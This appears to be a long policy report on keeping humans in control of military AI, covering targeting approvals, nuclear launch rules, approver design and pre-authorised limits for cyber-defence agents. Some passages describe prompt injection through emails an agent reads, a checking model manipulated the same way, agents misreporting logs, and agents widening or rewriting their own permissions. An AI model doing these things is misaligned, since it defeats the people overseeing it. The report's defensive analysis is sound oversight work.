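A naval accident supports the claim that design decisions matter. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain and a chief petty officer. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) reports that investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody who developed or deployed the system faced any known consequence. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, concludes that people need to exercise control at several stages,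 including development and use.

The reply to Santoro is that somebody still has to check the particular van. Suppose the model flags only vans that are at least 95% likely to carry fighters. Even if that figure is accurate, up to one flagged van in twenty is harmless, and the threshold can't show which one. A soldier who spoke to the driver at a checkpoint an hour ago might know. For each attack, the law also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify the target, and to call off the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection of civilians will gradually weaken if armed forces substitute probabilities for the qualitative judgments that the law requires.

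Circumstances also change after someone approves an action. Tan describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks, and whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation would be accountable for an unlawful attack on one of them. Decisions made when the system was designed don't settle these questions for a particular attack, and the commander's approval settles them only if its wording covers the change.

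Santoro rejects approval as the main safeguard only when the operator is badly short of time and has no information that the system lacks. Santoro is right that a click adds little in those conditions. In the warehouse case, however, the staff have a day or more and can telephone someone who has seen the building. Santoro's design argument is no reason to drop approval where the approver has both time and separate information.

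An office can use both. The commander should sign the settings that decide what the software displays, including the threshold and any encoded version of the commander's intent, after seeing what those settings would have produced on past cases. This matters because intent is hard to express in numbers. An order to stop the resupply without turning the town against the force contains two aims, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give the second. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* would give AI more latitude in gathering intelligence and require immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. That division is sensible but incomplete, because the list shrinks from 400 buildings to 40 during the gathering stage, before the required approval.

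For the particular case, the approval should describe the target and expire:

> An approval covers only the target it describes. It expires at the stated time, or as soon as anyone learns that the target has moved, dispersed or changed its use.

Under this wording, the swarm would need new approval once the tanks scattered.

### Five draft procedures for a ninety-second decision

Dynamic targeting leaves much less time. In the scenario in The Cove article, a recommendation arrives at 02:47 from a coalition partner's model, with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice. An outsider, such as an inspector general, could check some of the article's five draft procedures much more easily than others.

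In a call-and-response procedure, the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identity and any flag on the source of its data. The commander acknowledges each item by name before authorising. In urgent cases the commander signs a checklist instead. An outsider with the recording can confirm that the exchange took place, but can't tell whether the commander understood what a confidence score of 0.94 meant. With enough records, the outsider could test whether the scores are accurate, because about 94 in every 100 targets scored at 0.94 should turn out to be what the model identified.

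The bias flag marks recommendations from a model whose training data is suspect, because its origin is unknown, a partner supplied it, or someone recently updated the model. The flag adds paperwork and can trigger a later review, but it does not stop the strike. Where a unit logs model updates, checking that the flag was applied is simple, since every recommendation within a set period after an update should carry it. But a unit that uses only a partner's tool would have to flag every recommendation, and people would soon stop noticing the flag.

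A second authority would have to agree to strikes above a set threshold, such as a certain level of expected civilian harm. This is the easiest procedure to audit, because the record should show two names and two times. However, the second officer may be a subordinate who won't contradict the first. And if AI produced the estimate of civilian harm and set it too low, strikes that need a second officer's approval would not be sent for it.

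The legal officer's script has five questions: whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, whether the expected harm is proportionate, where the data came from, whether Australian rules of engagement allow the strike whatever the partner's standard, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. An outsider can check the first, third and fourth answers against records. The second is a judgment that another lawyer could review but not mark right or wrong. The fifth answer offers little to audit, but the question may be the most useful because it gives somebody a chance to voice a doubt. Thirty seconds allows six per question, so a unit may have to answer some before the recommendation arrives.

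The fifth draft requires a review after each AI-derived strike, with a record of the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any flags on the data. Formations would collect the records and use the lessons to update doctrine. Outsiders could learn more from this draft than from the other four, because patterns only show up across many strikes. The reviews would miss targets that the software wrongly ranked low, and they depend on the unit finding out who was in the building.

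If a unit could adopt only two of the five procedures, the second authority and the script's first question would be the best choice, because together they produce a named person and a piece of evidence from outside the software. All five apply late in the targeting process, but the article's proposed doctrine matrix would also cover earlier stages. The matrix has 45 cells, one for each combination of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI. Each cell would have its own standard, which the article leaves the Australian Defence Department to set.

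### Intelligence that never becomes a strike

Most intelligence work produces a document or a message, and the harm from an error in it spreads as other people rely on it. Releasing an assessment, naming a person as a threat and issuing a warning need different rules.

Whoever releases an assessment vouches that its sources support its conclusions. Generative AI makes that harder. Khlaaf, a specialist in safety audits quoted in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, points out that nobody could sift the thousands of data points behind some outputs to find an error. A reviewer can still test a sample. If a draft makes thirty factual claims, the reviewer could pick five at random, check them against the original reports and hold back the draft if any lacks support. If three of the thirty are unsupported, this catches at least one about 43% of the time. That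 rate is too low for an assessment that could start a military operation, so the reviewer of such an assessment should check every claim that the conclusion depends on.

Naming a person as a threat should have the strictest approval rule, because other agencies copy the name into their own databases and a correction may not reach all of them. An analyst should approve each name before it leaves the team that produced it, and should record at least one reason other than the software's score.

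Warnings should reverse the usual rule, so that a person must approve withholding or cancelling a warning but not sending one. A false warning wastes money and reduces credibility somewhat, but a warning that waits for approval may arrive after the attack. Software could send an urgent alert to a duty officer, or even to the threatened unit, without approval, as long as the alert is marked as unconfirmed.

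Published American intelligence rules require people to make only some of these decisions. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for analysis, requires products to describe their sources and explain their uncertainty. It was written for human analysts and does not require a person to approve the release of an assessment. Directive 191, on the duty to warn people of threats to their lives, comes closest to such a requirement, because it makes senior officers responsible for deciding whether a threat qualifies or an exception applies. However, they can decide only about threats that someone has noticed, and they will not learn of a threat if software ranks the relevant intercept last.

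Neither directive contains a general rule requiring a person's approval before an agency names someone as a threat. The White House's 2024 framework treated finished analysis produced by AI alone as a high-impact use, but NSPM-11 rescinded that framework. The remaining public statements are mostly assurances. For example, the CIA's head of AI, quoted by DiNapoli, has said the agency understands when it is important to have a human in the loop, but that statement doesn't specify when.

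### The unpublished US targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine but didn't publish it. Bloomberg reported on the document in June, and other outlets have relayed the report. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a human operator initiates each action under existing procedures, while the new text envisages systems in which AI could start some steps under a person's supervision. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the doctrine as referring to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

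Officials have been reassuring. One told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets, and that military officials still make the decisions to use force. Senior officers have said similar things repeatedly, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The retired general David Deptula told the site that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. (The kill chain is the process of finding and striking a target.)

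The reports and the assurances can both be true. An AI system might redirect a drone, open a file on the warehouse, request an estimate of civilian harm and propose a weapon, all without being asked, and then wait for a commander to approve the strike. It would have initiated four actions without autonomously selecting and striking a target. Also, the official's statement describes today's tools, while the doctrine covers systems the department may buy later.

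The phrase doesn't identify which actions AI may initiate, so Wondrasek goes too far in reading it as the end of the assumption that "a human always pulls the trigger". If those actions included firing, the weapon would probably count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and need senior review. The official assurance also leaves out a lot, since it would remain true if AI started every step except the last. That gap matters at the current pace of operations. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, the Pentagon's chief AI officer put the early strikes on Iran at 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes.

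The Pentagon could clear up much of this by publishing a list of which actions AI may start and which a person must start, without revealing any target or tactic. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* argues that doctrine must specify where people intervene. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Until the Pentagon publishes such a list, a programme office should write one for its own system.

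### Nuclear launch

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the one that governments most widely reserve for people. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The fiscal 2025 US defence act made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human actions. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 is stricter. Liang reports that it would prohibit AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

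All three focus on the decision or its execution and leave room for AI in the earlier steps. The Senate draft doesn't ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill from Senator Gillibrand would. Under the committee's wording, software could therefore draw up every strike option, as long as the president chose one. The president would then face the warehouse problem with fewer options to consider and far less time.

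The White House's 2024 framework, quoted by DiNapoli, banned using AI to remove a human from the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would extend the ban to early-warning software as well as targeting. But NSPM-11 ended that framework. The REAIM Blueprint has a similar passage but isn't binding.

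Even a rule that covers "informing" needs more detail to protect a president with perhaps ten minutes to decide. American warning practice is to seek confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radar, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. If one AI model combines the two feeds into a single score, the president loses the independent second source, even with an officer in the loop to approve the score. A better rule would require people to assess each feed separately and report any disagreement to the president before anyone presents a combined result.

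## Choosing the approver and designing the approval request

Once a unit decides that an action needs approval, it has to choose who will answer the request and what that person will see, and stop the agent from acting before the answer arrives. The leaked secret key for the certificate that 3,000 devices share is a good test of these choices.

### Who should approve

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem separates three human roles that organisations often merge. The operator approves or performs individual actions. The supervisor adjusts the agent's pre-authorised limits within policy, monitors what it does within those limits, and can stop it. The accountable owner sets that policy and answers for the outcome.

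An operator who also sets the limits on what the AI may do without approval could widen them to shorten the queue of requests, which is one reason to keep the two roles separate. NIST, the US standards agency, applies the same principle to administrators in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*: those who manage access should not also manage the audit records.

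Ghanem also wants the accountable owner to be independent of the team that builds or operates the models. This is awkward for armed forces because a network unit's commander normally answers for what the unit does. The unit could instead appoint someone from the operations staff, whose missions suffer when the agent makes a mistake. That officer would need technical help to understand the limits they sign.

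The person with the rank to serve as operator often lacks the technical expertise. A general can order 3,000 devices off the network but probably can't tell whether the leaked key is genuine. A certificate engineer can tell within minutes, but has no authority over the rescue team using some of the devices. A workable rule is to choose the lowest-ranking person whose authority covers everyone the action could harm, and have a specialist check the technical facts. Choosing someone more senior takes longer, because senior officers are harder to reach at night and usually know less about the network.

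| Action | Approver | Who checks the technical facts |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling an account on the operations staff's protected list | Duty operations officer | Night analyst |
| Isolating the logistics server | Officer responsible for that night's flights | Night analyst |
| Revoking the shared certificate | Duty operations officer at the headquarters above all the affected units | Certificate engineer |
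| Switching off a detection rule | Accountable owner | An analyst who handles that rule's alarms |

*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from The AutoPractices Project that 49 specialists helped to write, contains a definition that can serve as a quick test of whether a person can really act as an approver. The person must be able to understand the system and foresee its effects, decide in time, and act in a way that changes what the system does. A duty officer who has never learned what revocation does to a device cannot foresee its effects. One who is covering four other desks at 02:15 may not be able to decide in time. Ghanem holds that an operator without the necessary competence, information and time "is not oversight and should not be counted as such".

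The unit also has to put names on a roster. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that organisations must assign oversight explicitly rather than expect it to arise incidentally. They would spread it across several people. An operator might monitor single outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over time. This works only if each person knows which job is theirs. The roster should also name a deputy for every hour.

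### When two people should approve

Two-person approval mainly guards against one person doing serious harm alone, whether through their own account or a stolen one. After a cyberattack on the medical technology company Stryker in March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged organisations to require approval from a second administrator account for sensitive actions such as wiping devices. Someone who controls two accounts could meet that requirement alone, so a military requirement should specify two people.

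NIST's catalogue entry on dual authorisation, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to make it harder for pairs to collude. Under the entry on system changes, in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, both people need the skill to judge whether the change is correct, and both are accountable for it.

Opponents have defeated two-person control by targeting the people who exercise it. Pedersen's *Two-Person Control* (2017) describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, in which criminals threatened the families of two officials who held vault keys and stole £26.5 million. In the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow, an employee told the robbers which two guards held the keys and parts of the combination. A unit should therefore keep its roster of approvers confidential.

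A second approver may also catch an honest mistake by the first, though less reliably than a simple calculation would imply. Cymek (2024) calculates in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that if two people each independently find 70% of faults, together they find 91%. But Cymek also cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone.

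In Cymek's own laboratory experiments, people searched images for rare targets in a task modelled on breast-cancer screening. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks searched for significantly less time. When they couldn't see the marks, Cymek found no sign that they made less effort. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both cases, so a second approver is worth having even if the first approver's answer is visible. Hiding that answer is still better, though it may lead to more wrongful refusals, since pairs working without shared marks also raised more false alarms than individuals.

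Hiding the first approver's answer from the second does not help them catch errors that their shared screen fails to reveal. Suppose the screen does not reveal the error in 40 of 100 wrong requests, perhaps because the list of affected units is out of date. One approver who catches 70% of the visible errors stops 42 requests. A second who works independently from the same screen raises the total to about 55, and adding more approvers who use that screen could never raise it above 60. If the second approver instead uses a source that would expose all 100 errors, and again catches 70%, the pair stops about 83.

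The two people should therefore have different jobs. For the certificate, the engineer would check the key, the operations officer would telephone the units that use the devices, and the revocation would go ahead only if both agreed. A second approval takes time, so a unit should require one only for actions where a single bad approval could do irreparable harm. In its entry on dual authorisation, NIST also tells organisations to consider the risks of requiring two approvals where public safety needs an immediate response.

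### What the request should contain

Here is a weak request to revoke the certificate:

> Security action required. Compromised certificate detected. Confidence: 97%. Recommended action: revoke immediately. Approve or reject?

The approver can't see which certificate this is or that 3,000 devices depend on it. The 97% might be the chance that the key has leaked, that an opponent is using it, or that revocation is the right response. Rejecting the request also looks reckless, because the only alternative shown is to leave a compromised certificate in place.

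An adequate request for the same action, sent at 02:15, could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action and scope | Revoke certificate FD-12 for all 3,000 field devices. No other change. |
| Evidence | The secret key is on a public website. The certificate engineer confirmed the match at 02:05 with a separate tool. |
| Age and gaps | Network logs up to 02:10 show no misuse. Logs from two of the nine gateways have been missing since midnight. |
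| Uncertainty | The leak is certain. Nobody knows whether an opponent has used the key. |
| What depends on it | A rescue team is using 140 of the devices until about 06:00. Source: operations list, last updated at 18:00. Telephone the operations desk to confirm. |
| If nobody acts | Anyone with the key can pose as one of the devices and send false orders. |
| Alternatives | Install replacement certificates first, starting with the rescue team, and revoke at 06:30. Until then, accept FD-12 only from addresses the devices have used this week, which may cut off a few that are moving. |
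| Undoing it | Nobody can reverse a revocation. 2,700 devices can get a new certificate through another channel. The other 300 need a technician, about 100 hours of work in total. |
| Time limits | Answer by 02:35. After that, the request goes to the deputy chief of operations. Any approval lapses at 02:50. |

An officer can read this in a minute or two. The entry on the rescue team is probably the most valuable, because it could change the decision and the officer can check it with one call. The entry on the missing logs also matters, because without it "no misuse" would sound like a finding about the whole network.

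*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide to building AI agents, recommends some of the same contents, including a plain-language summary of the action. It also recommends a "modify" button beside "approve" and "reject", which would be useful here because the best answer may be to revoke the certificate at 06:30. The guide's traffic-light colours for reversibility are riskier, because they could reflect technical rather than operational reversibility. Isolating the logistics server might show green even if the flights would leave without their cargo.

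Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, want reviewers to be able to see which model and version shaped an output, where its data came from and which rules were applied. Most of this can be one click away from the main approval screen. A version number means little to a duty officer in the middle of the night, but a note that the supplier updated the model yesterday might make the officer more careful.

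### Getting key evidence from another source

A careful approver can still make the wrong decision if the agent wrote everything on the screen. The agent may have misread a log, left out an inconvenient entry or invented a detail. An opponent may also have influenced what it wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can change an agent's behaviour by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as emails.

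Having another AI model check the summary gives only partial protection. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that an attacker who can manipulate the first model may be able to manipulate the second in the same way.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend confirming the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. A unit can keep this manageable by checking only the few facts that would reverse the decision if false. In the certificate case, those facts are that the leaked key is genuine and that no essential mission is using the devices. The engineer can confirm the first with a mathematical test on a computer that the agent can't alter, and the operations desk can confirm the second by telephone. Two reports that the agent compiled from the same log count as one source.

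The description of the action needs similar protection. If the agent writes it, an officer might approve revoking one certificate when the stored command would revoke every certificate from the same issuer. Software with fixed rules should produce the "action and scope" entry directly from the command that will run.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the recommendation

Ghanem would also require the approver to form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. Ghanem reasons that people who see the recommendation first tend to adopt its assumptions, so they no longer provide an independent check.

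Researchers already use this sequence in experiments on advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, saw an AI system's prediction and explanation, and then gave a final answer. In the certificate case, the officer would read the evidence, choose "install replacements first" and record how sure they were. The screen would then show the agent's recommendation to revoke immediately and its reasons. The officer could keep or change their answer, and the log would record both the first and final answers.

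Even the adequate request above reveals the agent's recommendation, because its first entry is the action the agent proposes. A version that follows Ghanem's rule would have the neutral title "Decision on certificate FD-12" and list revocation among the options, without marking the agent's choice.

Ghanem treats the benefit of this order as a hypothesis that still needs testing. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant evidence from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people's initial choice conflicted with the AI's advice, they kept their choice in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong but switched in only 34% of the cases where it was right. Committing to an answer first therefore probably protects people against bad advice but also makes them reject good advice.

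Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI system each decide alone. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. This method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but the researchers calculated this by recombining decisions people had already made, so they haven't shown that it works on a live shift. The method needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

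The method often fails to correct the AI's errors, which matters for high-impact actions. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so for every 100 decisions the method gained about eight correct answers when the AI was right and lost about three when it was wrong. If following a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the advantage roughly disappears. Wrongly disconnecting a rescue team could easily do more harm than that. If the officer and the agent disagree about an irreversible action, the action should stay on hold and the case should go to someone more senior rather than be settled by majority vote.

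Recording a judgement first also takes time. If it adds ninety seconds to each request, a unit with forty requests a night spends an extra hour on them. In the earlier example of the officer's account, approval stopped being worthwhile after about twelve minutes, and ninety seconds is an eighth of that. The delay is easier to justify for a certificate that the unit can safely leave alone for twenty minutes than for an account from which an intruder is copying files.

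### Making the agent wait

Instructing an AI agent to ask for approval does not prevent it from acting without approval. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems ask people to approve actions as they arise. Many systems also rely on written policies that the AI model has to interpret and obey, which the researchers compare to asking the agent to promise to behave.

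The agent should instead lack the permission to perform the action. NIST's principle of least privilege, under which users get only the access their tasks require, also covers software that acts on a user's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of need, and checking authorisation afresh at every request. For the certificate, this would work as follows:

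1. The agent sends the proposed command to a separate approval service, which stores it where the agent can't change it.
2. The service shows the request to the engineer and the duty officer.
3. If both approve, the service verifies their identities and checks that they still hold the necessary authority.
4. The service rechecks the list of missions that depend on the devices. If the list has changed, it asks again.
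5. The service issues a credential that works once, for that command only, and then expires.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software that does part of this. It suspends the action, saves a snapshot, lets the agent do other work, and resumes the action with the same parameters after approval. This guarantees that the approved command is the one that runs, but the command may no longer be right. If a second rescue team switches on its devices at 02:40, an approval given at 02:30 is out of date. The recheck in step 4 and the short expiry deal with this.

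Convenience buttons can undo all of these controls. Wang and colleagues warn that "always allow" clicks and permissions for a whole session steadily widen what an agent may do, with no principled way to narrow it again. An officer who clicked "allow for this session" at 02:20 might unknowingly have approved another revocation at 04:00. For attack tests on live systems, Ghanem requires a separate, time-limited authorisation for each target. Other high-impact actions deserve the same treatment:

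> The agent shall hold no credential that permits a high-impact action. Each approval shall cover one stated command on one stated target, work once, and expire within fifteen minutes. The agent shall not be able to extend an approval or change its own permissions.

The unit still needs a way for authorised people to revoke a certificate by hand, in case the approval service fails.

### When nobody answers

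If the approver doesn't reply, the usual advice is for the agent to wait. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that it pause rather than proceed, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. This is the right starting point because no one has approved the action.

Waiting for approval can do harm, especially if the agent is halfway through a job. Suppose it has taken a firewall offline to replace its settings and then asks permission for the next step. If it pauses there, the network stays cut off or unprotected until somebody replies. The agent should ask for approval of the whole sequence before it starts, or restore the old settings if no answer comes.

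An opponent may also prevent the approver from replying, by flooding them with false alarms or disrupting the telephones. If the agent waits for a reply, the opponent has stopped the defence, but if it acts without one, the opponent can make it disconnect the unit's own devices. Wei and Shu see a similar difficulty when a military AI model becomes unavailable. Stopping may be safer than carrying on without the usual safeguards, but it leaves a force with no fallback brittle.

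The unit should therefore write down, for each action, who gets the request next and what the agent may do in the meantime. If each person on the list has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes, trying three in turn gives a 99% chance of an answer within fifteen. This assumes that one person's failure to answer does not make another's more likely, so the requests should not all depend on one telephone network. While it waits, the agent could accept the certificate only from familiar addresses, if the accountable owner has allowed this in advance. The restriction might cut off a few moving devices, but an engineer could lift it quickly.

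If nobody replies, the certificate stays valid under Ghanem's rule. The accountable owner should decide beforehand whether that is acceptable. Otherwise the outcome may depend on a timeout setting that a contractor chose during installation.

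## Authorising in advance the actions that cannot wait

Even when all the approvers are at their desks, they sometimes can't answer in time. Suppose an attack produces 90 requests an hour, a proper review takes four minutes, and four analysts are on duty. Each analyst can review 15 requests an hour, so together they can review 60, and the backlog grows by 30 an hour. A request that arrives one hour into the attack waits half an hour for review, and one that arrives after four hours waits two hours. In the earlier example of the officer's account, approval stopped being worth the delay after about twelve minutes. Here, counting the four-minute review, the delay passes twelve minutes for requests that arrive more than roughly a quarter of an hour into the attack.

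The unit could add reviewers, cut the number of requests, review each one faster, or give the agent authority in advance.

Six analysts could keep up with 90 requests an hour only if the requests arrived evenly and nobody took a break. With seven analysts, random arrivals and varying review times, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about two and a half minutes. Attacks come in bursts, so real waits would be longer. Adding analysts also can't shorten the four minutes each review takes.

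Grouping can reduce the number of requests. If thirty computers show the same malicious file, one analyst can decide on all thirty together, although one mistake then disconnects thirty people. Reviews usually get faster without anybody deciding that they should. To clear the queue, each of the four analysts would have to finish a request every two minutes and forty seconds. They would probably drop the telephone call to the affected unit, which is often the only part of the review that brings in new information.

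Giving authority in advance works best for small, frequent actions. Suppose 45 of the 90 requests each hour are to block an outside address for 30 minutes. If the agent may make these blocks without asking, 45 requests an hour remain, and the average wait under the same assumptions falls to about two minutes.

Even with no queue, an intruder may reach several more machines during a four-minute review, so the agent has to isolate a computer before an analyst reviews the decision. An analyst still has to look at each isolation soon afterwards, so advance authority makes isolation faster but saves the analysts little work.

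### Limits for isolating computers

Ghanem argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that for actions that leave no time to consult a person, the accountable owner should set limits in advance within which the agent may act without further approval. Any action outside those limits must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the agent may not take it.

Here is an invented example for a headquarters with 2,400 office computers.

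| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action allowed | Isolate an office computer from the network, leaving only its link to the management server. |
| Evidence needed | The computer's security software and a separate network sensor both report an intrusion within ten minutes of each other. The agent's own confidence score does not count. |
| Excluded systems | All servers. Every computer on the operations staff's protected list. Anything connected to weapons, radars, fuel or medical equipment. Anything outside the headquarters network. |
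| Rate cap | 20 isolations in any hour, and never more than a quarter of the computers in one office. |
| Notice | An automatic telephone message reaches the user's duty desk within one minute. |
| Expiry | An isolation ends after 60 minutes unless an analyst extends it. A computer that no analyst has reviewed regains only messaging and orders. |
| Rollback | Any analyst on shift can reconnect a computer within two minutes. Staff test this every month on 20 computers at once. A failed or overdue test suspends the agent's authority. |
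| Stopping the agent | Any analyst on shift can halt further isolations with a switch that the agent cannot change. |
| Audit | The system opens a ticket for every isolation. An officer from outside the shift reviews them all on the next working day. |
| Owner and end date | Colonel J. Doe, deputy chief of operations, set these limits on 1 December 2026. They end on 28 February 2027 unless the colonel signs them again. |

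Suppose at 03:00 a malicious program spreads to 35 computers within a few minutes. The agent isolates 20, reaches its cap, and sends the analysts one request to isolate the other 15. Those 15 stay connected for perhaps five minutes longer than they would without a cap, and the program may spread from them to other computers.

The cap is worth that drawback because it limits the damage from a false alarm. The security software and the network sensor might both use the same supplier's list of malicious addresses. If a faulty update adds the headquarters' own mail server to that list, all 2,400 computers look infected. An agent without a cap could disconnect the whole headquarters before anyone could intervene. With the cap, 20 people lose their connection, and the analysts learn that something is wrong when the agent hits its limit. The colonel should therefore base the cap on how many computers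 the headquarters can lose for an hour, rather than on how many an attack might hit.

The expiry time has to depend on how many analysts are on duty. Four analysts can review 20 isolations in about 20 minutes, so an hour is long enough even if other requests come in. One analyst would need 80 minutes for the same 20 reviews, and some infected computers would get part of their access back before anyone had looked at them.

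An opponent who knows the limits could also exploit them by faking intrusions on the 20 computers that matter most that night. The protected list and the cap for each office reduce this danger, but only if the operations staff keep the list current.

### What American forces say and do

On 27 April 2026 the Army brought executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon for a wargame, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reported that the participants included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. In the scenario, a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific has become a cyber war, and an opponent's AI launches repeated waves of attacks that adapt to the Army's defences.

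The exercise was closer to a seminar than a simulation. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes how each executive suggested ways to handle the conflict and officers asked questions. This format couldn't show whether agents would defend a network better than people. Many of the executives giving advice also sell the tools.

The main result was the policy question of whether human involvement should vary with the situation. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, raised it because the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Eubank of Army Cyber Command told staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" setting out how much autonomy agents get in different circumstances. The Army does not appear to have published one.

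However, the Army has started buying the technology. In August it asked companies for a system called IRON, under a pilot called Project Griffin. IRON would automatically isolate computers or block traffic when suspicious activity meets set thresholds, and open or update a ticket for each action, according to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reported that administrators would be able to adjust the confidence thresholds, stop pending actions within seconds and undo the agent's commands.

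Those are sensible features, but a confidence threshold is a weak safeguard on its own because it doesn't limit how many computers the agent can disconnect when a high-confidence judgement is wrong. An office that buys such a system should add a rate cap, a list of excluded systems and a named owner.

Pugh has described Griffin's agents as responding alongside a human operator for now, and "perhaps in the future even autonomously" (AFCEA, *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*). In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services, which had taken part in the wargame, and World Wide Technology for the pilot. The work is worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

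By August, Army Cyber Command had 17 teams of agents searching the Defense Department's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Eubank had said earlier that no agent was free to take on risk, and added in October that all work was still "human-in-the-loop". Military staff watch the agents do routine tasks, and a governance board in the command decides which tasks they may do unsupervised, as Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.

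The board resembles the arrangement in the example, because people decide in advance and task by task. It would be stronger if one named member signed each decision. Eubank may also use "in the loop" to mean something looser than approving each action. Ceder reports that every team of agents checks in with a human team daily. An agent can do a lot between check-ins, which matters little if it only searches for intruders but would matter if it could isolate computers.

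Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that Eubank also said none of the agents had strayed yet, and described a plan to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". Good behaviour under tight limits is some evidence for loosening them slightly. It is little evidence of how an agent would behave under wide limits, because the agent has had few chances to do serious harm.

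Axios reported in April that US Cyber Command, which covers all the services, has ruled out fully autonomous deployment but is testing different levels of human oversight. Pre-authorised limits are consistent with that position as long as somebody supervises the agent and can stop it. Plans for offensive work may be harder to reconcile with it. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that Army Cyber Command sent to possible contractors about ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme at an early stage. Under the plan, its agents would move autonomously through an opponent's systems and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling a threat or deleting it.

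The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's shared network, expects AI to change routine work the most. Brian Hermann, who heads its cyber acquisition, said AI could eventually do 75% to 80% of what a defensive cyber operator does each day, MeriTalk reported. He added that the department was not ready to let AI make defensive decisions on its own at scale, partly because an opponent could poison or hijack the AI.

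Hermann's route to greater autonomy has two steps. At first, AI would write rules for responding to attacks, and people would approve each rule. Later, some rules would take effect as soon as the AI proposed them. The second step goes further than pre-authorised limits because an agent whose new rules take effect at once can in practice rewrite its own limits, a decision that Ghanem reserves for people. It would be safer to let the AI adjust details, such as which address to block, and leave the types of action and the caps to the accountable owner.

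### The argument over machine speed

Supporters of wider autonomy begin with the speed of attacks. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The tracker projects one minute by 2028. Attackers have also automated large parts of their operations. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used an AI coding agent to automate 80% to 90% of the work against about thirty targets.

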